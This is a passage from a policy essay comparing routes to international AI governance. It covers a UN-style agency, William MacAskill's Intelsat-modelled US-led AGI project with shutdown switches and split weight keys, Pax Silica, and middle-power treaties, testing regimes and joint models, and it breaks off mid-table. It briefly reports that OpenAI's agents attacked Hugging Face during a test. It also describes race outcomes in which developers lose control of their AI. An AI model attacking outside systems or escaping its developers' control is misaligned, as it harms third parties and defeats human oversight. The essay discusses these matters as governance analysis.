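The Seoul promise on thresholds shows how easily such commitments lapse. Governments were supposed to develop thresholds in time for the Paris summit, but the Paris declaration contained none, and the Nordic appeal of 2026 again mentions thresholds without defining any. The companies went further at Seoul, promising not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain limits. But the promise was voluntary, and each company could choose its own limits.

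In November 2026 President Macron of France launched a separate appeal, the Paris Call. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, promising mechanisms for shutting their systems down. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the appeal lacks effective enforcement.

### What the institution would do

Researchers proposed several designs for an international AI agency in 2023. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Lewis Ho and colleagues described separate bodies for building scientific consensus, setting and monitoring standards, sharing access to AI and conducting safety research. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an organisation that would certify countries, rather than companies, as having adequate rules. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries. The UN's scientific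 panel now does roughly the consensus-building work. The Nordic appeal's three functions cover some of the rest, and they require very different things of the United States and China.

**Standards.** Both governments would have to make their developers run the same tests and report the results in comparable form. They could do this under their own laws without admitting foreign officials, so standards are the easiest of the three functions for them to accept. This would be a moderate step for China, which already has binding AI rules. The Trump administration would have to turn a voluntary accord with six companies into a legal requirement, or at least persuade the companies to adopt the common tests. The Nordic appeal directs its call for mandatory testing at companies, but only governments can make a test mandatory for everyone.

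Countries would also argue over what a worldwide standard should contain. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a requirement to test models before release would not have prevented the attack. A useful standard would have to cover how laboratories contain a model while they test it. Rules on what a model may help with can also hurt defenders. Hugging Face's co-founder, Clément Delangue, told the Security Council that his company had used a Chinese model to fight off the attack because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American ones. If a worldwide standard had required every model to refuse requests like Hugging Face's, the company would have lost that help, unless the standard exempted defenders vetted in advance.

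Verifying that developers follow the standards requires much more from both countries. Evaluators would need access to unreleased models and to records of how developers trained them, which are trade secrets and may also be military secrets. The United States and China would each have to open their companies to people who answer to an organisation with members from the other country, and neither has offered to do this. The phrase "enable verification" in the Nordic appeal could also cover a weaker arrangement, such as an institution that approves national evaluators and publishes methods for them to use. China would then have to trust American evaluators' reports on American models, which it would probably do only if its own experts could repeat some of the tests.

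**Convening.** The third function is to call a meeting when an AI system crosses an agreed threshold. If an unreleased American model crossed a threshold for hacking ability in an internal test, the company would learn of it first. The company would have to tell the US government, which would have to tell the institution. The institution's staff would then have to confirm the result and invite the members. Either the company or the government could stop the process by keeping quiet. A convening duty therefore requires both superpowers to pass domestic reporting laws and to share results that a rival would like to have.

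The institution would not need their help with models already on the market. Its staff could download an open-weight Chinese model or pay for access to an American one, test it, and call a meeting themselves if they found a danger. They would learn about the danger later than the developer did, but probably earlier than most governments do now.

It is unclear what the members would do at the meeting. A fact box by the Norwegian news agency NTB, printed with Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026), *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*, summarised this function as calling in the states that cross the thresholds. The English text of the appeal provides only for states to meet when thresholds are crossed. Washington would find it much easier to attend a discussion of a dangerous model than to be called in for having allowed one.

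### Slow talks and weak texts

Critics of UN negotiations have a good example in autonomous weapons. Governments began discussing them in Geneva in 2014 and, shortly before the Bridgetown summit, extended the talks again, to 2028. If a limit on computing for AI took even four years to negotiate, then at the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues cite, developers could by then stay within the limit and still train models as capable as those that needed 81 times as much computing when the talks began.

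Some recent processes have been faster. The scientific panel published its first brief about a year after the General Assembly created it, and 29 states signed the agreement for China's organisation a year after China proposed it. But both were easier to agree because neither restricts anybody. A better reply is that states could agree on the purpose of a limit and the procedure for changing it, then let a small technical committee update the numbers. This would keep the rules current once they existed, but it would do little to shorten the first negotiation.

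Another complaint is that a text everyone can accept will contain very little. At New Delhi, the United States and China endorsed voluntary language about spreading AI. Even the Nordic appeal, which neither superpower had signed at its launch, does not explicitly suggest slowing AI development, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes. Stubb himself said the options were to compete, cooperate or slow down, and he preferred cooperation.

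Whether a weak agreement is worth having depends on its purpose. For incident reports, a short agreement on a common form and a list of contacts would be worth having if the United States and China joined, because most of the relevant incidents will start at their companies. For tests before release, a strict standard without the two countries might do more good than a weak one with them, if enough countries refused to buy untested models. One agreement could cover both purposes, with a minimum that every member accepts and stricter optional parts. But governments might sign the minimum, claim credit for it and never adopt the rest.

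### Votes and vetoes

Any of the Security Council's five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto a binding order, so either country could block any order against its own laboratories. No country has a veto in the General Assembly, which approved the scientific panel despite American objections, but its resolutions on such matters aren't binding.

A new institution could write its own voting rules instead of adopting the UN's, but it would be hard to find rules that both superpowers would accept. The United States would not join, for example, if each of the UN's 193 members had one vote and decisions needed a two-thirds majority, because 129 states could then set rules for frontier laboratories, nearly all with none of their own.

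Votes could instead be allocated by computing power. On Epoch AI's latest figures, the United States would have 72% of the votes, China about 10% and everyone else about 18%. The United States could then block any decision that needed a majority, while China could block only decisions that needed more than 90% of the votes. China and most other countries would refuse this arrangement.

A possible compromise is to use different voting rules for different decisions. Limits on training could require the consent of both superpowers and a majority of members, while a simple majority could be enough to publish test results or call a meeting. The United States and China could then each block limits on what their companies build, but could not stop other countries from learning about AI and discussing it. The Trump administration might reject even this. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told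 the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

### Enforcement against the two that matter

A worldwide institution could not force the United States or China to obey it, but supporters can reply that no other design could either. Under MIRI's draft, either country can block an inspection of its own sites, and only the other poses a real threat to it. If one broke a worldwide agreement, its rival could still respond as it could under MIRI's draft, and the other members might join in.

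Those members could also restrict sales. Macron argued in a message to the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before gaining access to markets. Trager's certification plan works similarly but targets whole countries. An American company that wanted customers in thirty or more countries would then have a commercial reason to accept independent tests, whatever its government thought of the UN. The threat is weaker against Chinese developers of open-weight models, which users can download without buying anything, and it doesn't cover models that a company keeps for its own research. Washington might also respond with tariffs or by withholding chips, and governments that depend on American technology would have to decide how long they could keep the restrictions in place.

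An NRK interviewer asked Norway's minister for digitalisation, Torgeir Micaelsen, what an appeal changes. He conceded that it was a fair question, but said that because a few companies in a few countries control the research frontier, there was little choice except to use every diplomatic and political means available.

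## The case for a US-led group of allies

The Trump administration rejects UN oversight of AI but has spent the past year building its own coalition, Pax Silica. That coalition protects supply chains and does not limit what anyone may build. Some researchers think the United States and its allies could go much further and develop the most powerful AI together. Washington would make most of the decisions, and the other members could block a few.

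### Why build on the leading country

The most detailed proposal of this kind is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can.

MacAskill favors a US-led group mainly because he considers it feasible. American companies already own most of the chips and build the strongest models, so no project can succeed unless the US government thinks it serves American interests. A US-led group would not need China's consent, and no vote in the Security Council could stop it. He accepts that a UN project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China.

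Another argument is that a single project would be freer to slow down. The American lead over China gives any one American company little room to pause, because its closest rivals are other American companies. If OpenAI stopped for three months to study a worrying model, Anthropic or Google might overtake it. A project with a monopoly inside the alliance could stop for three months as long as China was more than three months behind.

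The allies would get some say over a technology that few of them could build alone. Their involvement might also protect everyone else. If AGI gives enormous power to whoever controls it, several democratic governments are less likely to let one leader seize that power, because each would fear being pushed aside and insist on checks.

### How the satellite consortium worked

MacAskill models his plan on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. He and Rose Hadshar recount its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). In the early 1960s the United States was behind in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. It wanted a quick success, and for its satellites to reach developing countries before those countries turned to communism. The telephone company AT&T planned its own system,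 but American officials expected it to serve only rich countries.

Congress set up the company COMSAT in August 1962 to build a global satellite communications system with other countries. Two years later the United States, several European states, Canada, Japan and Australia signed the interim agreements that created Intelsat. American officials had kept the UN out of the talks because they feared Soviet delays and expected developing countries to ask for one vote per state.

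Votes depended on how much each country was likely to use the system, estimated from telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1%, and a limit on later members' votes kept its share from ever falling below 50.5%, so it could block anything. But on fourteen important matters it also needed 12.5% of the votes from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so it needed some European votes too. If members still disagreed after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for certain decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions but not stop them if the other three allies sided with the United States. In practice most decisions were unanimous.

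Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered every continent by 1969. The United States had promised to renegotiate in return for favourable initial terms. The permanent agreements of 1973 capped the US share of the votes at 40% and took management away from COMSAT. The Soviet Union started a rival system in 1971, which stayed small. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, after cheaper competitors appeared and the Cold War ended.

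This history shows that Washington once gave allies real votes over a strategically important technology, although it had the money and know-how to proceed alone. Doing the same with AI would be harder. Armed forces could run their own classified satellites alongside a commercial network, but a general AI system that plans deliveries can also plan attacks, so the United States would have more reason to keep it secret. The US government also controlled every rocket in the West that could launch satellites, whereas private companies own nearly all the AI chips.

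### Intelsat for AGI

The proposed founders are the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence, and four countries that chipmaking depends on (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Taiwan makes most of the chips, but it is not a founder because its presence would make China less likely to join. MacAskill assumes that Washington would refuse to accept China as a founder, but both China and Taiwan could join later.

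Members would pay for the project, receive a share of its profits and, if they are countries, vote in proportion to their shares.

| Holder | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10%, half of it divided equally and half by population |
| Buyers of shares, sold in stages | 23%, with votes for countries but not for companies |

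A country is in good standing if it stops training frontier models and does not attack members. In return, it gets access to some of the project's models, a promise that members won't use AI against its sovereignty, and a small free share, which for Barbados would be about 0.03% if 180 countries qualified. Countries that refuse would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

The project would hire one or more existing AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as they would otherwise attempt. Members could not train a model with more than 10²⁷ calculations outside the project unless the project approved and could check that the model was not learning to automate AI research. That limit is about a thousand times higher than the one in MIRI's draft treaty, so it would not affect most ordinary AI work. The project could change the limit as training methods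 improved.

Half the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. If engineers can make it work, the project would also encrypt each model's trained parameters, or weights, and give every founder a part. Six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could unlock a model. This is meant to stop the United States from taking the finished AGI for itself.

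Splitting the key protects a model better in storage than in use. A data centre has to unlock the weights to run the model, and half of the data centres would be on American soil. If American officials copied the weights while the model was running, the other founders' parts of the key would no longer protect it. To prevent this, the allies would have to notice the attempt and use the switches in time.

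### Two votes

Suppose the project is running and countries have bought all the shares on offer. The US government wants to start a much larger training run, and every other member would rather wait. The size and timing of a run are not on the project's list of major decisions, so a simple majority is enough, and the United States wins 52 to 48. The other members could only have prevented this earlier, when the project wrote its general safety policy, because that policy needs two thirds of the votes.

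Six months later the model is ready and Washington wants to release it. Release is a major decision, so it needs two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine.

| Who supports release | Votes | Founders in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | 52% | 1 of 9 | Fails |
| All nine founders, nobody else | 67% | 9 of 9 | Passes, barely |
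| The United States and everyone except the other founders | 85% | 1 of 9 | Fails |
| The United States, five other founders and half of the non-founders' votes | about 78% | 6 of 9 | Passes |

(The last row assumes that the eight smaller founders have equal shares.) Any four founders can therefore stop a release, even if they are four of the smallest. Other major decisions include which company gets the contract, what limits to put on the values developers train into the AI, whether to publish a model's weights, and whether a country is in good standing. The United States can block all of these too, because the others have only 48% of the votes between them.

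The allies' power depends heavily on the rule about founders, but the draft treaty in the appendix to Forethought's proposal omits it. Under the draft, the third coalition in the table would succeed even though every founding ally opposed it. The United States might not need a coalition at first. Until countries buy some of the 23% on offer, only 77% of the shares carry votes, and the United States' 52% gives it 67.5% of those votes, just over two thirds. It would have the same proportion if companies bought everything on offer. The omission may be an oversight, but a government negotiating over the draft should insist on restoring the rule.

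### Why Washington might agree, and MacAskill's doubts

The United States would share the cost with its allies, which could matter a great deal if the largest training run costs $1 trillion by the end of the decade, as Forethought expects on present trends. It would also have first claim on the best chips and could recruit researchers who would hesitate to help one country dominate the rest. The allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, close their markets to American AI or start their own project, which MacAskill calls an "Airbus for AGI".

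He recognises that such threats sound far-fetched today. They become more believable if governments expect AI to transform the world within a year or two, because a country that might lose all its power will take bigger risks. He thinks the project is most likely to happen in that scenario, but that American leaders are more likely to see AI as something on the scale of electricity or the internet.

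MacAskill also worries that his plan would make decisions slow and bureaucratic and concentrate so much power in one project, and he is unsure it would be better than well-regulated private development. He calls the choice of founders unjust to most of the world's population and defends it only because it may be the one feasible way to get any international control. He also expects many of his numbers to be wrong. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of the work as unfinished and says the researchers do not plan to take it further. The plan is therefore best read as a worked example that governments could adapt after a shock.

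### Buying shares instead of votes

A model called open global investment would give foreigners influence without a treaty. One or more companies, probably American, would develop AGI under their own country's laws, and people, funds and governments worldwide could buy shares in them. Chinese investors could buy too, perhaps with a cap on each country's share, such as 20%. The US government would promise not to nationalise the companies or force foreigners to sell.

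The main advantage of this model is that much of it already exists. It may also be less unequal than it looks. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. For worldwide ownership of shares, it is roughly 0.9. For a project controlled only by Americans, each with an equal say, it would be 0.96, because Americans are about 4% of the world's people.

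But shareholders might have little say. The companies could give some shares far more votes than others. If founders' shares had 1,000 votes each and ordinary shares had one, founders with 0.1% of all the shares could outvote everybody else. Even a large foreign shareholder could not stop Washington from banning exports of the best models, whereas four governments could block a release under MacAskill's plan. Shareholders might also want a faster release because they profit from sales, although they would share the losses if the technology caused a disaster.

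Open global investment does little to stop a race unless governments favour a single company, because competing companies would face the same pressure to hurry as they do now. Supporters of open investment would answer that investors in rival countries would gain something from an American success, which might make their governments a little less desperate to develop transformative AI first.

### What exists in practice

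Pax Silica has produced three main texts so far. The first two had many more signatories than the third.

| Text | Signatories | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | At first the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea; others joined later | Secure supply chains for AI |
| Declaration on AI opportunity, June 2026 | 35 countries and other economies | Policies that favour growth over strict regulation |
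| San Francisco Declaration, 15 November 2026 | The United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Britain | Protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure; set up working groups |

The State Department launched Pax Silica to reduce "coercive dependencies" on foreign suppliers (VOA, 2026). Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January (Jewish Insider, *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration*, 2026). By the end of the June summit, the group had 24 member countries plus the European Union and Taiwan (Bean, *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*). The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists at least seven of MacAskill's nine founders as members. Canada is not a member, and Bean mentions its exclusion among the common criticisms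 of the group.

The San Francisco Declaration covers sensitive technology, including software and knowledge, whose theft or transfer could give an opponent a military advantage or economic leverage. It also covers the infrastructure that AI supply chains depend on, such as ports, energy and communications networks. The full text, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), proposes working groups on innovation policy, the use of AI in important industries, supply chains, secure supply-chain hubs, and security and resilience. It contains no capability threshold, no duty to test models and no limit on training. It is also not legally binding and provides no money, as Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”* points out.

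Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). It is unclear whether they have. Key4biz reports that Brussels had earlier objected to the vague definitions, to the word "superintelligence" and to possible effects on the EU's freedom to regulate. The Americans may have tried to address the objection to "superintelligence", since, according to a footnote in the declaration, some participants take "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence.

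Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, said in remarks published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that the United States would win the AI race and make American-led systems the global default. He does not present Pax Silica as a way to slow anything down. The June declaration goes further, committing its signatories to growth over strict rules, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). A government that wanted to add safety limits would have to change Pax Silica's purpose as well as its text.

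The closest overlap with MacAskill's plan is protection against theft. The alliance would lose its lead if a model were stolen, and model weights fit the declaration's definition of sensitive technology. If the security working group agreed on how laboratories should guard their weights, the agreement would be useful to a later joint project, even if members adopted it only to keep ahead of China.

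At the G7 summit in France in June 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led group to protect against the risks of AI, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. The San Francisco Declaration, five months later, did not take up the idea.

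### If China keeps racing

A limit that binds only the allies does not slow a Chinese laboratory. MacAskill replies that China would have good reasons to stay in good standing, including access to models, trade and the promise about its sovereignty. But the offer looks weak from China's perspective. Even if every country qualified, China's population would bring it only about 0.9% of the shares. If it also bought the whole 23% on offer, it would have about 24% of the votes, too few to block a major decision. In exchange, it would have to stop its own frontier training. It would also have to trust the promise about its sovereignty after the United States had AGI and China did not.

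The better reply is that the project could work without China if its lead were long enough. If methods keep improving at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a rival with a fixed supply of chips would need about a year to match a training run three times larger than its own, and about two years to match one ten times larger. More Chinese chips would shorten the lead, and a successful theft would end it immediately. Larger runs would also bring AGI sooner. MacAskill accepts this because he would rather have AGI earlier in a project that can stop than later in a race that can't. That is reasonable if the project does stop, but if American leaders believed China was close behind, they might use the lead to get further ahead instead.

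Asked about the San Francisco Declaration, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said China opposed "exclusive groupings" in AI, according to VOA. China could also retaliate against a trade ban. It is the largest refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average market share of about 70%, according to International Energy Agency figures in The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*. The members may not want such a sharp break with China. Days after signing the declaration, Australia agreed to hold an AI dialogue with China.

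### Whether the votes would mean anything

Eight countries sharing 15% of the votes would have little influence on most questions. Critics can object to this, but MacAskill intends it. Forethought describes the core idea as giving other countries influence over only a few decisions, so that the project stays fast and the US stays interested. Still, four founding countries that could stop the release of an AGI would have far more influence than they have over OpenAI or Google today.

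The United States might not respect a vote it had lost, and the founders' power rests on data centres, switches and keys that could fail in a crisis. Intelsat's record is encouraging, since the United States accepted a lower share of the votes in 1973. But it had expected its technical lead to shrink and bargained with that in mind. MacAskill and Hadshar note that the United States may be less willing to accept a similar deal if its dominance in AI grows. A promise to renegotiate within five years of AGI might then favour the United States, because it could need its allies much less by then.

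### If the United States leaves

Allies have recent reasons to worry about depending on Washington. In December 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year (Hürriyet Daily News, *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*, 2026). In June the US government had halted the release of an Anthropic model. At a meeting in Ottawa the same month, an AI policy advocate said that people working at the leading American laboratories did not consider their own government "a reliable, good-faith actor", according to BetaKit. The speaker was anonymous under the meeting's rules, so the remark is weak evidence of what laboratory staff think, but it shows what was worrying people in Ottawa.

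An American president who left the project would take half the data centres and probably most of the engineers. The allies could refuse to supply new chipmaking machines, which would hurt the US within a few years, but the chips already installed would keep working. If AGI were months away, the harm would come too late to matter. The allies would also have given up large training runs of their own while they were members, so they would restart from behind.

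MacAskill proposes that the other democracies form a coalition before they negotiate with Washington. The Europeans did this in 1964. They considered threatening to build a rival satellite system, found that they lacked the technology, and accepted the best terms they could get. Today's allies have a stronger position, because American chips depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. But they could not use that leverage if each made its own deal with Washington first.

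## The case for middle powers acting without the superpowers

MacAskill wants the other democracies to form a coalition so that they can bargain better with Washington. Some people think such a coalition should act even if neither Washington nor Beijing ever joins. The Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* argues that both superpowers have put national advantage ahead of cooperation on safety, so the job of building international safety rules falls to middle powers in Europe, Australia, Canada and parts of Asia. The claim about the superpowers fits both governments' records so far, but it is much less clear that middle powers could do the job. BetaKit reported that an adviser at the Ottawa meeting in June 2026 said "nothing would happen" if Mark Carney called for a pause in AI development. The adviser took this as a reason to build a coalition first.

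### The Vassal's Wager

Weaker countries usually protect themselves by allying with a stronger one. AI Scenarios' *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) argues that this works badly in a race to superintelligence. The paper assumes that no agreement stops the race and that AI eventually does most AI research itself. The country with the best AI then improves its AI fastest, so its lead grows until no other country can resist it. Such a race can end with one superpower dominating the world permanently, with a trailing superpower attacking before the leader becomes too strong, or with developers losing control of their systems.

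A middle power is too weak to win the AI race or to stop it alone. It can back one superpower, which the paper calls the Vassal's Wager. For the wager to succeed, the patron must win the race, avoid a war with its rival, keep control of its AI, and then respect its ally's sovereignty when the ally has no means of defending it. If these four conditions had, for illustration, chances of 50%, 80%, 80% and 70%, the wager would succeed about 22% of the time (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7).

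The country would still face most of that risk if it stayed neutral. A war or an AI takeover would affect it anyway, and it would still depend on the goodwill of whichever superpower won. With the same figures, neutrality is the better choice only if whichever superpower wins has more than a 35% chance of respecting a neutral country. The argument therefore supports stopping the race much more strongly than it supports refusing an ally.

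Forethought recommends something close to the wager in its newsletter. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence and advises middle powers to help the United States beat China in return for guaranteed access to the best models. But the guarantee would be reliable only as long as the United States needed its allies. If, within a few years, superintelligence let the United States make everything it now imports, the country could ignore the guarantee. If AI progress levelled off, the allies would keep some bargaining power, and the wager would look more like an ordinary alliance.

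### A treaty to stop superintelligence

The researchers who named the Vassal's Wager, from the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI, have also designed a treaty that middle powers could start by themselves. It would work in steps:

1. Members accept common limits on AI development and inspections to check them. The designers suggest borrowing Articles IV to IX of the draft by Scher and colleagues.
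2. The treaty takes effect once its members have at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population.
3. Members then control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and restrict imports of AI services from them.
4. The treaty lists red lines for AI research and a penalty for crossing each one. As an outsider's research becomes more dangerous, the penalties rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation.
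5. In extreme cases, members may treat the research as equivalent to an imminent armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

Rich countries alone could not meet the population condition. The EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia together have more than a quarter of the world's output but only about 9% of its people. The EU and India alone would narrowly meet both conditions. Waiting until the group reaches 20% protects the early signatories, because none of them has to confront a superpower until the group is large enough to matter.

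All members impose each penalty at the same time, so a superpower has to spread its retaliation across the whole group. As more countries join, countries that stay out lose more. If the EU and India started the treaty and the United States then joined, members would produce nearly half of the world's output, and China would face a far more damaging embargo. China could do much the same to the United States by joining first. The designers hope that each superpower will eventually fear being the last one outside.

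Sanctions are less likely to work the closer a superpower thinks it is to superintelligence. In the payoff table at the start, a superpower gains one point by racing, whatever its rival does, so sanctions that took away more than a point would make it hold back. If it expected superintelligence to bring total victory within two years, the gain might be worth 100 points, and no embargo would be enough. The designers accept this, and included the right of self-defence partly for that reason. But any strike would be against a nuclear-armed state. AI Scenarios doubts that middle powers with nuclear weapons could deter AI development by threatening to use them, because nobody could say exactly which research would trigger an irreversible response. A threat to bomb data centres could be more limited, but members would find it just as hard to say what would trigger it.

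In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, praises the proposal's honest account of what it would take to stop superintelligence from outside. But he thinks such a varied group of governments could never be persuaded to accept it.

### Testing as the price of entry

Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr propose that a coalition of middle powers use access to its customers as leverage over AI companies. In a commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), they suggest that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members let companies sell AI only if it meets common safety requirements, including mandatory tests before release and independent audits.

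The members would first have to agree on the tests. LaForge and Orr want them to arrive at the Geneva summit in June 2027 with a joint agenda and clear red lines for frontier AI. The members would then need people able to do the testing, so the plan includes pooled money for safety institutes, shared test facilities and a common system for reporting incidents. After that, a developer that wanted to sell in any member country would submit its model for testing, and members would keep out any model that failed the tests or whose developer refused to submit it.

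The superpowers would have to do much less under this approach than under the treaty. No government has to join anything, and a company can keep building larger models as long as they pass. But the coalition may be hard to assemble. India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil did not sign even the non-binding Call for Control at its launch. ECFR observes that most middle powers care more about innovation than about regulating AI, and cites Japan's AI law and India's light-touch approach.

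The EU has already tried to set conditions for foreign developers, and Leicht thinks its experience is discouraging. Brussels has delayed enforcement of its AI Act several times. He expects companies to get the American government's help in escaping any requirement that becomes a real burden. In his view, such rules work best when mid-level officials settle them before politicians take much notice, as happened with the EU's data-protection law, and AI is now far too prominent for that. His objection is strongest against rules that would change how companies train their models. Tests and audits are a smaller demand, and six American companies accepted an external auditor in September's White House accord, so a coalition that relied on a similar auditor would be asking them for little new.

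### A frontier model of their own

Abecassis and colleagues want their bridge powers to build frontier models together so that they can split the cost of training. Running a model costs more as it gains users, but training it costs the same however many countries use it, so ten countries that trained one together could each pay a tenth of that cost.

Under their plan, members would contribute money, chips, data or researchers, and receive licences to use the models, perhaps in proportion to what they put in. The researchers would work together in a few central laboratories, and data centres in several countries would share the computing. Appointed managers would run the project under the members' oversight, so each decision would not need every member's consent. The project would bet on new methods, and on models reliable enough for governments and regulated industries to trust, rather than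 try to match American spending.

ECFR proposes a looser "capability club", led by the EU, whose members would run joint research programmes. The EU would let other middle powers use its planned AI gigafactories (very large computing centres) if they contributed money and shared their own computing power. The club would also offer its AI to developing countries, which now mostly choose between American and Chinese systems.

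In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey (2026) also argue on safety grounds that access to a foreign model gives a country no influence over how the developer trains it or how soon the next one arrives, and Washington can withdraw that access, as it briefly did in June 2026. They suggest starting a partnership with a small group of countries, in which Sweden, for example, could provide low-carbon electricity and researchers, and others could provide chips. Techniques for training one model across several countries have improved quickly since 2023, though nobody has shown that the newest ones work at the scale of the largest training runs. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey also concede that a partnership would not automatically put safety first.

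The estimates of what this would cost differ enormously:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| The leading training run of 2028, projected by Abecassis and colleagues | $6.6 billion |
| The leading computing cluster of 2028, by the same projection | $20.6 billion |
| The EU's planned investment in gigafactories | €20 billion |
| A joint frontier project, estimated by Leicht | $500 billion over four years |
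| Stargate, the data-centre programme led by OpenAI | $500 billion |

Each projection for 2028 covers one training run or one cluster, but a developer needs many experiments and several generations of hardware to stay at the frontier. The projections may also be too low, since they put the cost of the leading run of 2026 at about $1.1 billion, whereas Anthropic's Dario Amodei had predicted $5 to $10 billion. Leicht's figure covers a whole programme. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed, he estimated that it would need about three million of Nvidia's recent Blackwell-class chips. The EU's five planned gigafactories would together hold about 500,000 advanced chips, a sixth of that number.

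Leicht's estimate for the joint project comes to $125 billion a year. American companies' capital spending in 2026 was expected to exceed $700 billion, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*, which is more than five times as much. Much of the American spending goes to serving customers, which the project would not have to match. The project would cost under 0.4% of the combined output of Europe, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea. They could afford it, but Leicht doubts that any finance ministry would pay for a speculative venture with no clear way to earn the money back. He thinks the project probably won't happen, and that every six months of delay adds about $100 billion to its price.

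Abecassis and colleagues are more optimistic, partly because they would accept a model somewhat behind the frontier. They point to DeepSeek and Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier at a much lower cost. A model that trails by some months might be good enough to run a tax office, but it would be a weaker defence against hackers using the best American model. Brookings prefers an even more modest joint effort, concentrated on industrial AI and critical infrastructure, where American companies are less established but China is already strong.

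### Stopping, regulating or entering the race

Supporters of all three strategies speak of middle powers working together, but they would have them do incompatible things.

| | Treaty | Market access | Joint development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stop the race | Regulate it | Enter it |
| American models | Restricted while the United States stays out | On sale once they pass the tests | Useful until the members' own are ready |
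| A frontier model built by members | A breach | Allowed if it passes | The goal |
| Needed from the United States | Its eventual signature | Companies that want the customers | Chips and coding agents |

If France, Germany and Japan joined a treaty with the limits in MIRI's draft while training a model to rival the best American one, they would breach it almost immediately, because its limit on training runs is far too low for a frontier model. The United States could reasonably ask why it should stop when they had not. Leicht notes that many safety advocates have been reluctant to support European frontier models because such models would add another competitor to the race.

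The treaty also undermines conditional market access. Under conditional access, an American company can enter the market by passing a test, but the treaty would restrict its sales until its government joined, however safe its models were. Joint development depends on American goodwill in its early years, and an embargo would destroy that goodwill.

Testing and joint development fit together better. Both need engineers who understand frontier models, and a coalition with a decent model of its own would lose less by turning a foreign one away. Its testers would have to be independent of its developers, though, or American companies would accuse the coalition of rejecting their models to help its own.

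### What the market threat would cost

A coalition's threat to keep a company out of its markets works only if the company would lose more by leaving than by complying. In a hypothetical example, an American company earns $40 billion a year from its models, 30% of it in the coalition's countries. The coalition demands two months of tests and audits before each release. If the company refuses, the coalition bars it from selling its models there, directly or through a cloud provider.

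By refusing, the company loses $12 billion in revenue. Half of that went to running the models, so it loses $6 billion in profit. If it recovers half of the lost profit by selling some of the freed computing capacity to customers elsewhere, refusing costs it $3 billion a year.

By complying, the company spends $0.5 billion on the tests. It also releases its new models two months later everywhere, because it prefers to launch worldwide on the same day. If those models bring in an extra $6 billion of profit a year, the delay costs $1 billion. Complying therefore costs $1.5 billion, half as much as refusing. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

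| Assumption changed | Cost of refusing | Cost of complying | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.0 billion | $1.5 billion | Comply |
| The coalition provides only 10% of revenue | $1.0 billion | $1.5 billion | Refuse |
| Sales elsewhere recover 80% of the lost profit | $1.2 billion | $1.5 billion | Refuse |
| The tests take six months | $3.0 billion | $3.5 billion | Refuse |
| The company delays its release only in the coalition | $3.0 billion | $0.8 billion | Comply |

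On these figures, a coalition that accounts for more than 15% of the company's revenue could obtain a two-month test but not a six-month pause, let alone a permanent halt. Even when the company obeys, as in the last row, criminals elsewhere can use the untested model against the coalition's customers two months before those customers get the tested one.

The coalition also loses something if the company leaves. Suppose its customers pay $12 billion for services that are worth $36 billion to them, a net benefit of $24 billion. Their loss depends on what they can use instead:

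| Replacement | Value to customers | Price | Coalition's yearly loss |
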